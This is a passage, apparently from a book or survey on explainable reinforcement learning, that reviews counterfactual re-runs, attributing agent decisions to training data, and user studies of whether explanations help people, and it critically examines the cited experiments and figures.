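Treating the random seed as an input makes the rest of the episode deterministic. The analyst can rewind to any step, change one quantity and re-run the episode from there. In the notation of causal models, P(failure | far key) is the failure rate among recorded episodes in which the key was far away, while P(failure | do(far key)) is the failure rate when the analyst places the key far away, regardless of what would normally determine its position.

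One of their experiments closely resembles the red-door problem. An agent in a T-shaped maze had to collect a pill at the left or right end. In the ordinary mazes, the pill was always on the left with one type of floor and on the right with another. Agent A trained only on these mazes, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

| How often the agent went left | Agent A | Agent B |
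|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, ordinary mazes | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Pill placed on the left, whatever the floor | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Floor set to the type that marks the left, whatever the pill's position | 99.6% | 51.5% |

Anyone watching the ordinary mazes would conclude that both agents go to the pill. In fact A was following the floor. Its 53.6% comes from averaging over the two floors:

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(f)

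With a pill on the left, A nearly always goes left on one floor and rarely on the other, so the average is close to half. The same formula gives the effect of a far key on the invented agent. If 80% of doors are blue, as in the original recording, moving every key to the far room would make the agent fail in 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 71% of episodes. The analyst couldn't have calculated this from the original recording because it contains no episodes with both a blue door and a far key.

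Recordings can also hide a real cause. In another experiment, an agent had to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes already open. It succeeded in 97.4% of the episodes in which it picked up the key and 98.9% of those in which it didn't, so the key seemed irrelevant. When Déletang and colleagues controlled whether the agent took the key, it succeeded 97.9% of the time with the key and 49.7% without. Left to itself, the agent had rarely skipped the key unless the door was already open.

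These small mazes were designed to have a hidden cause, and the researchers knew where to look. They acknowledge that finding the right hypothesis is the main difficulty in practice. They give no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 runs per model, the gaps above are far too large to be due to chance.

A similar confusion occurs in agents that weren't designed to have it. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from either. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) froze the opponent whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. The average score of a DQN agent fell from 19 to −15, and that of a PPO agent from 18 to −15. An IMPALA agent's average fell only from 9 to 6, which could be chance.

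Freezing an opponent should make the game easier, so extra difficulty is an unlikely explanation. To check this, Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 games and a modified version of each, and people scored higher on the modified version in 13 of them. Both they and the earlier *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the frozen opponent, conclude that the agents rely on the opponent's position. But a frozen paddle also produces images the agents had never seen, which might confuse them for other reasons. A more specific test would place the opponent's paddle at the wrong height and check whether the agent's paddle moves to match it.

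All these tests start with a suspected cause, but when the analyst doesn't have one, a program can search for candidates. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, find the smallest changes to a state that would make the agent choose a different action, and the surrounding region of states where its action stays the same. At the mouth of the passage, such a search might find that moving the key into view makes the invented agent enter. The method requires a state made up of separate, discrete features, and it explains one action at a time. A different action doesn't always change the outcome, so the analyst would still need to run the episode to the end.

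### Changing an action instead of the situation

A counterfactual re-run can also change one of the agent's choices while keeping the situation the same. Suppose the agent fails an episode in which it goes past the entrance to the passage at step 3. The analyst restores that moment, forces the agent to enter, and then lets the policy continue. If the agent succeeds in 19 of 20 continuations after entering and in one of 20 after going past, entering raises the success rate by 90 percentage points.

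Both options need to be run repeatedly, because comparing 20 new continuations with the single recorded failure would confuse the effect of the action with chance events in that recording. The result also depends on what the policy does next, since the agent could enter the passage and immediately turn back.

Step 3 may not be the only step that caused the failure. An agent that enters the passage at step 3 finishes at step 28, so one that enters at step 25 can still finish at step 50. Any return to the mouth of the passage by step 25 would therefore give the circling agent another chance to succeed. Repeating the test at later steps would show when it becomes too late.

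*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a program that automates such re-runs in a simulated driving task. At every state, COViz forces the agent's second-ranked action, follows the policy for a few more steps, and then restores the original state. Viewers see both versions of the car on the same screen. In the study, each alternative lasted seven steps, long enough to show a lane change but too short to reveal circling.

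### Choosing an episode and testing its alternatives

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, use re-runs to explain why an agent took a whole path. They first score every recorded episode τ by the average importance of its steps:

I(τ) = average of [ (max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)) × R(s, a) ]

The part in round brackets is ordinary state importance. For R, they tried several measures and preferred one they call V-Goal, which compares the estimated value of the current state with that of the episode's final state:

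R = | V(s) ÷ V(final state) |

For example, if the Q-values in a state differ by 0.4, the state's value is 0.6 and the final state's value is 0.8, then R is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and the step scores 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. They describe R as closeness to the goal, which makes sense when values are positive and rise towards the goal. But in a task that gives a reward of −1 per step, accurate values are most negative far from the goal, so R would be higher there.

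Clifford and colleagues then pick the episode with the best outcome from among the highest-scoring ones. At each of its states, the program makes the agent take a different action from the original and lets the policy continue. They suggest branching only at critical states in future, which would give the viewer fewer alternatives to consider.

They tested the method on Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing its tip up to a target height, and LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land. The episodes came from throughout training, so some were poor.

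| Average of the five top-ranked episodes | State importance only | With V-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, steps (fewer is better) | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| LunarLander, reward | 117 | 207 |
| LunarLander, steps | 1,000 | 319 |

V-Goal made little difference in Acrobot but a large difference in LunarLander, where the episodes chosen by state importance alone ran until the time limit. For the single episode selected with V-Goal, every alternative took longer in Acrobot and earned less reward in LunarLander. For the episode selected with state importance alone, some alternatives did better than the original.

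Part of this result may come from picking the episode by its outcome, which favours lucky episodes. New continuations will tend to look worse even if the alternative actions are just as good. Re-running the original action from each state as well would make the comparison fair. If the aim is only to find good episodes, sorting them by reward would be simpler.

The method also explains successes better than failures. In the invented grid, it would probably select a 12-step success, and the alternatives to that episode would not help explain the circling. Clifford and colleagues say it offers less insight into a fully trained agent, whose episodes are mostly of similar quality. They did not test whether people found the explanations useful.

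### Whether a worse alternative explains the choice

Clifford and colleagues present worse alternatives as an answer to the question "Why this, and not that?" This conflates whether the action was good with what made the agent choose it.

In the ordinary T-shaped mazes, agents A and B both go to the pill, but A's choice depends on the floor and B's on the pill. Re-running an episode with only the action changed can't distinguish them, because forcing either agent to the other end would lose the reward. Re-running it with a different floor can, because the floor might influence the choice and the agent is still free to choose.

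The consequences of an action can still be part of the explanation. Training strengthens actions that led to reward, so a policy may have a habit because of good outcomes in the past, but supporting this claim requires evidence from training. Some agents also predict the results of each option before acting, like the StarCraft 2 agent that estimated its chance of winning after each purchase. The analyst can change one of these predictions and see whether the choice changes. This tests the influence of the predicted outcome, which may differ from the outcome in the re-run.

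Amitai and colleagues are more cautious, writing that their method "does not explicitly answer the original 'why' question", although viewers may infer an agent's preferences from what it gave up. They therefore also combined it with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into parts, such as the reward expected from driving fast and from changing lanes. The combination helped people identify the agents' preferences better than either method alone. Reward decomposition shows what the agent expects from each option, so it comes closer to explaining the choice if the agent does choose by comparing these values.

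### Steering the agent into unfamiliar states

An agent that always starts in one room may never show what it would do in another. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, address this by letting a second policy take over for a while:

1. The agent plays normally until a randomly chosen moment.
2. An exploration policy steers it somewhere it rarely goes, for a fixed number of steps.
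3. The agent's own policy resumes and plays to the end.
4. Viewers watch what the agent does after it regains control.

Steering the agent into a random state with legal actions ensures that the state is reachable. Placing it there directly would be simpler, but could create situations that are impossible to reach.

The researchers tested the method in a grid with four connected rooms. Participants watched ten clips of an agent and then predicted its behaviour when it started in a different room. In one task, they chose which of three videos showed the agent, and in the other, they predicted whether it would succeed.

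| Clips shown | Correct video (chance: 33%) | Correct prediction of success |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | 4% | 63% |
| States where the agent was most certain of its action | 15% | 64% |
| After steering to unfamiliar states | 36% | 69% |

The improvement in the first task was statistically significant, but each group had only ten people, and 36% is barely better than guessing. The other clips misled people badly, which is more striking. People who watched those clips had seen the agent do well from its usual room, but in the test it usually failed, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded. The steered clips seem to have corrected that false impression without giving people a reliable understanding. In the second task, the groups did not differ significantly.

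Frost and colleagues also wrote the exploration policy by hand, which is feasible in a small grid. In a more complex environment, that policy would have to be learned and might miss important states.

Steering changes many things at once, including the agent's position and what it can see, so it can show that behaviour changes and narrow down the possible reasons, but it can't isolate one. Suppose the analyst steers the invented agent into the far room and then releases it. If the agent picks up the key and finishes the task, it knows how to use a distant key and its problem is getting there. If it walks past the key, failing to search is not its only problem. If the agent has memory, the analyst must feed its network every observation along the way, or the agent will resume with a memory that doesn't match its surroundings.

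### Causes inside the network

The same approach can test what an agent remembers. In an experiment by Déletang and colleagues, a cue at the start of a wide corridor showed two agents which way to turn at the end. Both turned correctly in at least 97% of runs. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite side of the corridor halfway along, the first agent still turned correctly in 99.6% of runs. The second did so in only 10.7% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other, because it had no internal memory and had kept track of the cue by walking along the matching wall.

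Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how networks come to depend on particular objects during training. At regular intervals, they calculated saliency maps for the same 50 inputs and added up the highlighting on each object. They call the objects' shares of the highlighting an attention profile. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the profile comes from a change in the network.

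In Breakout, DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended training with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The researchers say these attention profiles alone can't establish whether a policy uses the highlighted objects, so they changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Altering a similar number of pixels in the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

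| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attention moved to the ball and paddle before scores rose in Breakout | correlation over training |
| DQN and QR-DQN depend on the colour of the bricks | tested by recolouring them, with controls |
| In a version of Pong with two balls, agents mostly went for the ball that got more attention | correlation between attention and choice |
| Changing which ball earns reward changes both attention and choice | tested by training agents with different rewards |
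| Storing more past experience for reuse in training increases DQN's attention to bricks | tested by varying the amount, with three agents per setting |

The recolouring test shows that a feature of the image affects behaviour, but not that it does so through the activity highlighted by the saliency maps. To test that, researchers would have to change the network's internal signals directly. With the invented agent, they could save its memory from a run in which it has seen the far key, insert that memory into a run in which it hasn't, and see whether the agent enters the passage. As a control, they could insert the memory from a run without the key.

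Such tests matter because people can easily read unsupported explanations into saliency maps. Beylier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of the claims they based on these maps.

### When a re-run cannot settle the question

Sometimes the analyst can't restore an earlier state of an episode. A physical robot can't return to exactly the same moment, and a company may supply recordings of its agent without the simulator. If new episodes are possible, the analyst can assign door colours and key positions at random and compare average rates. This answers the question about the far key, but not whether a particular failure would have been a success under different conditions.

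If new episodes are impossible too, the answer has to come from a model. Déletang and colleagues consider an agent that takes a red reward when one of two gates is open, and ask which reward it would have taken if the other gate had been open instead. They trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, and used these to calculate a 99.2% probability that the unknown agent would again choose red. They assumed that the unknown agent was one of these two types, and nobody can check the answer by experiment.

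*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how an observed episode would have gone with different actions but the same chance events. The paper uses this model to improve learning, but a similar one could help explain recorded episodes. Any errors in the model's predictions would then carry over into the explanation.

Some factors can't vary independently. Moving the key to the far room always lengthens the route, so no test can change the key's room while keeping everything else the same. Some combinations of factors are possible in the simulator but never occur in use. If the agent fails when the analyst paints the door purple, the reason may only be that it has never seen a purple door.

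Changing one factor at a time can miss the causes of a failure when an episode contains several, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the invented agent fails whenever the key is far away, and also whenever the door is jammed. In an episode with both problems, moving the key or repairing the door makes no difference unless the analyst does both, which testing all four combinations would reveal. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, so the analyst will usually have to choose a few factors to test together, and can miss a cause outside that selection.

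## Tracing a behaviour to the data the agent was trained on

Re-running episodes can show what triggers a behaviour, but not how the agent learned it. Suppose the invented agent goes past the passage because many trips to the far room ended in failure during its training. Changing the door or the key in a re-run would not reveal this. To test it, an analyst has to change the training data and retrain the agent.

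### Why fixed data make the question easier

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting in the environment. An analyst can delete some episodes, retrain, and compare the two agents, knowing the rest of the data stayed the same.

An agent that learns online collects its own data. If the analyst deletes an early episode, the policy changes and the agent then collects different episodes, so a comparison with the original agent also includes the effects of those later differences. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) therefore treats attribution for learners that change their own future data as a separate problem.

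For online training, *RL-IF* (2026) needed 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of deletions even in FrozenLake, a tiny grid game. Scores that allowed for changes in later data had an average correlation of 0.69 with those effects, compared with 0.54 for TracIn, an older method. The TracIn figure has a standard error of 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance.

### How trajectory attribution works

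Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the smallest part of an offline dataset whose removal changes a decision. Trying every possible set of trajectories would take too long, so they remove one cluster at a time:

1. A sequence network processes each training trajectory, and the program averages its outputs to get an embedding.
2. X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself, groups the embeddings.
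3. The program adds up the embeddings and rescales the total to get a single embedding for the whole dataset. It does the same for the dataset without each cluster.
4. The researchers train one agent on all the data and another without each cluster, keeping the algorithm, starting weights and other settings the same.
5. In the state they want to explain, they compare the retrained agents' actions with the original agent's action.

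The rule for choosing a cluster has two stages:

K = the clusters j with the largest d(a, aⱼ)

attributed cluster = the j in K with the smallest W(D, Dⱼ)

Here, a is the original action, aⱼ is the action of the agent trained without cluster j, and d is the distance between them. D and Dⱼ are the embeddings of the full and reduced datasets. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to produce the other.

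Suppose the invented agent learned offline from 200 episodes and goes past the passage when the key is far away.

| Invented cluster removed | Episodes | Retrained agent's action | Action distance | Data distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short successes | 120 | enters | 1 | 0.60 |
| Failed trips to the far room | 15 | enters | 1 | 0.10 |
| Successful trips to the far room | 25 | goes past | 0 | 0.15 |
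| Circling in the near room | 40 | goes past | 0 | 0.20 |

Removing the failed trips and removing the short successes both change the action, but the rule picks only the failed trips because removing them changes the data less. The rule would pick a cluster even if no removal changed the action, since all the action distances would tie at 0. An analyst should report "none" in that case.

### What the first experiments showed

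Deshmukh and colleagues grouped 60 training trajectories into ten clusters for a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the agent moved right in cell (1, 1), the method attributed the move to one of these clusters. The researchers displayed three trajectories from that cluster. One passed through the cell, and the other two were elsewhere in the grid.

They conclude that distant experiences can influence a decision, which is plausible because the value of a move depends on what can happen later. But they removed the whole cluster, including the trajectory through (1, 1), so the result doesn't show that the distant trajectories mattered on their own.

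The attribution shares can also mislead, because a cluster with a share of zero can still have affected the agent's actions. Removing the cluster of falls into lava changed the action in about 14% of cells, as much as removing any other cluster. But the method attributed no decisions to that cluster, because removing it changed the data embedding more than removing the clusters it competed with did.

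The Seaquest results are harder to interpret. The researchers cut 717 trajectories into 30-step pieces and grouped these into eight clusters. Removing any one cluster and retraining changed 90% to 94% of the agent's actions. Two agents choosing at random from the game's 18 actions would differ about 94% of the time. Without a comparison that removed random pieces, it is unclear whether the clusters' content mattered or whether any retraining would have changed most actions.

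Deshmukh and colleagues also write that the original agent's estimated value at the start matched or exceeded that of every retrained agent, but their own figures contradict this. In Seaquest, the original agent's estimate was 86.0, while two agents retrained with a cluster removed had estimates of 87.3 and 89.2. Those two clusters together received 57% of the attributions.

In a small study, ten people chose the trajectory that best explained an action in the grid world, and 70% of the time they picked one to which the method had attributed the action. When they could choose several, nine people picked one of the attributed trajectories, but another attributed trajectory was chosen no more often than a random one. Even close agreement wouldn't validate the method, because people judge which experience would be a sensible reason for an action. They don't test which data the action depended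 on, as retraining does.

### What later researchers could reproduce

Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a study named after the original, tested its main claims.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state | partly supported |
| Trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable pattern | partly supported |
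| Distant trajectories influence decisions | partly supported |
| People can identify the attributed trajectories | not confirmed |

The original evidence on distant trajectories was mostly pictures, so the follow-up study also measured how far the attributed trajectories were from the state in question. It could not support the claim about human judgement because the original experiments were too limited.

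Removing the attributed cluster also left the agent with four equally good moves in cell (1, 1), because only the removed data had favoured one direction over the others. The agent's new action therefore came from the way the program breaks ties, not from a different preference learned from the remaining data.

The attributions were unstable across training seeds. Over five seeds, one cluster's share averaged 0.50 ± 0.24, so an analyst who trained only once could conclude that the cluster explained about a quarter of the decisions or about three quarters.

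Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more favourable in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They found the method effective in the grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. However, participants had more difficulty interpreting its explanations in the more complex environments.

### Attributing actions to segments

A long trajectory can contain several behaviours, so attributing an action to all of it may be too vague. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, first divide offline trajectories into behaviours:

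1. A network learns a set of 16 or 128 codes and assigns each step the closest one, using the states and actions up to that point.
2. The program builds a graph in which each node is a code.
3. Spectral clustering divides the graph into groups of strongly linked codes. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of link strengths to place linked codes near each other, then applies k-means.
4. For each group, a separate model learns to copy the actions in the matching segments.
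5. The program attributes the agent's action to the group whose model makes the closest prediction.

The link from code i to code j has the weight

w(i, j) = frequency of transitions from i to j + λ × (distance between the codes)²

The second term is supposed to group similar codes, but as printed it does the opposite. With λ = 0.4, it adds 1.6 to the link between two codes at a distance of 2 and nothing to the link between identical codes. Either the formula contains an error or the program works differently from the description.

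| Environment | Clusters | Clear examples | Less informative clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid with lava and two goals | 12 | crossing lava, approaching a goal | five kinds of exploration, two "transition stages" |
| Seaquest | 10 | filling oxygen, moving left | three called "exploration variety" |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | leaping forward, falling and recovering | less distinct boundaries between behaviours |

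Rishav and colleagues say that many of the clusters show exploration because the data came from partly trained agents. They chose λ to make the clusters easy for people to interpret, so the clusters' readability is not independent evidence that the method works. They also report "high accuracy" for the attributions but don't give a figure or say how they identified the correct answers.

The method removes no data, so it shows which recorded behaviour an action resembles but not which data caused it. For example, if an agent learned to turn left from short successful episodes, the closest match to a left turn may still be the model trained on circling.

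### Agents with several objectives

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, study agents that balance two objectives, such as a robot's speed and its energy use. A user sets the weight of each objective. For each setting, the researchers record 25 new episodes from the trained agent, cut them into 20-step pieces and cluster the pieces. They train a copy of the agent on all the pieces, then train further copies without each cluster. The effect on objective i is

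ΔRⁱ = (return with all clusters − return without the cluster) ÷ return with all clusters

The trade-off score, |w₁ΔR¹ − w₂ΔR²|, is high when removing a cluster helps one objective and harms the other. The HalfCheetah scores leave out the weights w₁ and w₂, so they can't be compared with the scores for the other two robots, which include them.

With equal weights, removing one HalfCheetah cluster raised the return for speed from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the return for saving energy from 2,129 to 1,813. Videos of that cluster showed small, slow hops, which fits the result. The paper's discussion gives the opposite result, that the removal saved energy and reduced speed.

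The copies didn't always match the original agent. For a swimming robot with equal weights, the original's speed return was 130, while the copy trained on all the data reached 100. Removing one cluster raised the copy's return to 126. A change of this size could come from retraining, and Rajapakse and colleagues don't report repeated seeds. The HalfCheetah result is more convincing because the original and the full copy differed by only about 10% in speed, while removing the cluster changed it by 34%.

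TREX also differs from Deshmukh and colleagues' method in what it can explain. TREX's data come from the finished agent, so it can show which behaviours a copy needs in its training data, but not which experiences the original agent learned from.

### Why the data mattered

The failed trips in the invented training data could affect the agent's action because they taught it that entering the passage leads to failure, or because they contained rare information about the layout. Removing them would change the action in either case.

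In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) separate the effect of an experience from the effect of its penalty. They trained a simulated car that stores its Q-values in a table, and logged every update to those values. They then replayed three versions of the log in its original order: the full log, one without the bad experiences (such as collisions and leaving the road), and one that kept those experiences but removed their penalties. The results table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal.

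| Training stage | Full log | Without bad experiences | Without their penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the results differed by at most two drives. In two stages, keeping the experiences without their penalties was worse than removing them altogether. A likely reason is that the dangerous actions still earned reward for moving forward.

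The same approach can explain a single decision. At one junction, the car braked and steered left, which had a Q-value 6.14 higher than accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead in the same state had taken the car off the road. Without that experience, the Q-value for accelerating was higher by 1.49. With the experience but without its penalty, the Q-value for braking was higher by 0.48. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 change, or about three quarters.

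These figures are exact for the recorded log, but they don't show how the car would have explored if the experience had never happened. Irfan and colleagues also trained the car only once per stage. In the full task, the bad experiences made up 22% of the updates, and the researchers didn't run a comparison that removed as many ordinary updates. Part of the overall effect may therefore come from the amount of data they changed.

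### Which control runs are needed

Removing data and retraining is a real intervention, but a single retrained agent may act differently by chance. Suppose retraining alone changes a particular action 10% of the time. If ten clusters are each removed in a separate retraining run, and these chance changes are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one removal will appear to matter even if none does.

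A control in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) is an example of better evidence. Nautiyal rewarded a language model for answering one nonsense word with another, so the cause of the behaviour was known. Removing the rewarded episodes reduced the share of test prompts that produced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of random episodes had no effect with any seed.

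Clusters can also hide each other's effects. If the invented data contain one cluster of failed trips with red doors and another with blue doors, either cluster alone may be enough to teach the agent to avoid the passage. Removing one at a time would then leave the behaviour unchanged, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that failed trips don't matter.

For offline data, a full test would include these runs:

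1. **Retrain on all the data with several new seeds.** This shows how often the action changes when no data are missing.
2. **Remove each cluster, using the same seeds.** Compare how often the action changes.
3. **Remove random episodes instead.** Match the cluster's number of episodes and, as far as possible, its number of steps.
4. **Remove similar clusters together.** Ten clusters form 45 pairs, so it makes sense to start with those that contain the same behaviour.
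5. **Keep the cluster but change its rewards.** This tests whether the agent learned from the outcome of those episodes or from something else in them.
6. **Run the retrained agents in new episodes.** A different action in one state may not change the behaviour as a whole.

In the invented example, suppose the agent enters the passage with one of ten seeds after training on all the data, two of ten after training with random removals, and nine of ten after training without the failed trips. That would be good evidence that the failed trips taught it to go past the passage.

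With ten clusters and five seeds, the first three steps require 5 + 50 + 50 = 105 training runs. Gradient methods avoid most of these runs. *CUPID* (2025), for example, uses gradients to estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's policy. These estimates also need controls. In Nautiyal's experiments, ranking training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, matched or beat the best targeted method with two of three seeds. An analyst could use gradients to choose one or two clusters, then test them by retraining with fresh seeds.

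## Testing whether an explanation helps people

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. For example, re-running episodes may prove that a distant key makes the invented agent circle, but a reader who misunderstands the result could repaint the door to try to stop the circling. The easiest check is to ask people whether they understand, but their answers often don't match what they can do.

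### Opinions and performance

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) showed 12 people two explanations and asked, "Does this explanation make sense?" For each explanation, 75% answered with a plain yes. *CausalXRL* (2026) collected ratings of statements such as "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves". Both are subjective measures, which record opinions. An objective measure would check whether people can correctly predict the next move in a new situation.

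In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of measure in an experiment outside reinforcement learning. They showed curves with some parts highlighted to 200 people and asked them which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each curve. They controlled how much of the highlighting covered the part that determined the class.

| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions (chance: 50%) | People who said they understood how the AI works |
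|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

With the worst highlighting, people did barely better than guessing, yet more than a third said they understood. Good predictions don't prove understanding either. With fully correct highlighting, 23 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, but nine of them described the wrong rule and two described none. Some may have learned a pattern they couldn't put into words. In the invented grid, someone who blames the red door would predict ordinary episodes as well as someone who blames the distant key, because the two always occur together.

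Ratings and performance sometimes agree. People rated Boggess and colleagues' summaries of robot teams more highly and also answered more questions correctly with them. But people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS without becoming more confident. They preferred SySLLM's text but didn't recognise agents better with it, and they found behaviour graphs less demanding but didn't make clearly better decisions with them.

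### Tasks with checkable answers

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people do, which they call actionability. Ratings show what people prefer, but they may depend on who takes part and how researchers word the questions. Researchers often declare an explanation successful based on its ratings, without testing it on the intended task or audience.

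For debugging, they propose four main tasks, shown here with questions about the invented agent.

| Task | Example question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it turn left or right here? | may be easy to guess, and explains little of a long episode |
| Identify the goal | Is it trying to reach the green square or avoid it? | requires agents trained with different rewards |
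| Predict the next sub-goal | Will it look for the key or go to the door? | researchers don't agree on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Change the situation | What change would make it enter the passage? | finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing |

An explanation can also give away the answer. One that names the next action makes the first task trivial, and one that shows a changed situation may make the last task trivial. When people work alongside agents, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the team completes its task and how often its members get in each other's way. They also recommend recording how long people take, although this measure is noisy.

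They would still collect ratings, partly to see whether people's confidence matches their performance, because someone who is confident and wrong may be worse off than someone who received no explanation.

Another common task is choosing the better of two agents, which is a fair test only if the agents differ enough. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used average score and survival time as the correct answers when people compared Pac-Man agents. Two of its agents survived for 708 and 696 steps on average, a difference of less than 2%, so someone who saw no difference in survival would have understood them quite well.

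One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people find faults in an agent, a task similar to what a developer does. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people watched a full episode of a normal agent and one of a flawed agent, then said which agent had a malfunction. They answered again after seeing the explanation. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether people improved, but some of the improvement could come from having more time to think.

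A fault-finding score should also count false alarms. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) reported both the share of abnormal decisions that people found and the share of their reports that were wrong. If four of 40 decisions are faulty, someone who reports all 40 finds every fault, but 90% of the reports are wrong.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could work out what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

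- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for each step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants saw an image of the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals that agent had. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent acting in a similar situation, a text and chart summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, a saliency map for its next action, and a sentence naming that action.

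Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) gives the full counts. The middle columns below show the number of correct answers out of about 100.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
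| Summary of expected rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so 100 guesses would usually include 17 to 33 correct ones. Nine of the 16 results are within that range and one is below it. Only the video did better than chance for every goal.

Some of the higher numbers partly reflect which answers people favoured. With the next-action sentence, people chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, whatever the agent's real goal, and were right in only 32% of those cases. People often couldn't have worked out the goal from the sentence, because in nine of the 20 game situations, agents with different goals shared the same best action. The summary of rewards worked better for "lose a life", which people chose 75 times and got right in 68% of cases, probably because it was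 the only goal with negative rewards.

When participants used the saliency maps, their most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the image people consider important for a goal differ from the parts that matter to the network.

### Confidence without accuracy

People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. About 38% of these were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. With the next-action sentence, only 20.8% of "very confident" answers were correct. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video, where 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" ones were correct. Across all the explanations, the correlation between a person's average confidence and their accuracy was 0.159.

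Participants also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |

People rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding, but they were correct only about half as often with it. The summary of rewards had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of ease or understanding.

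The ranking of the methods is less certain than the mismatch between ratings and accuracy. Towers had developed both the video method and the summary of rewards. The video was the only explanation that showed the agent moving, and no group watched ordinary clips, so its advantage may have come from showing more behaviour rather than from how the program chose the clip. Several participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and there were no attention checks during the questions. Each question concerned a single decision, so the study doesn't show whether people understood how or why episodes vary.

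### How people generalise from examples

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) studies how people use examples of an agent's behaviour to predict what it will do in other situations. One way, imitation, is to find the most similar example and expect the same action. Another is to infer the agent's goal, then work out how it would achieve it. The researchers wrote programs that choose the most useful examples for each approach.

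Simulated learners did much worse when the examples were chosen for a different learning method from their own. In a grid of coloured tiles, a program that learned by imitation predicted 78% of the test actions from examples chosen for imitation, but 11% from examples chosen for inferring the reward, which is below the 20% expected from guessing.

The researchers then tested 147 people on the grid and on a simulation of HIV treatment, with the medical names disguised.

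| Task | Examples chosen for imitation | Examples chosen for inferring the reward | Chance |
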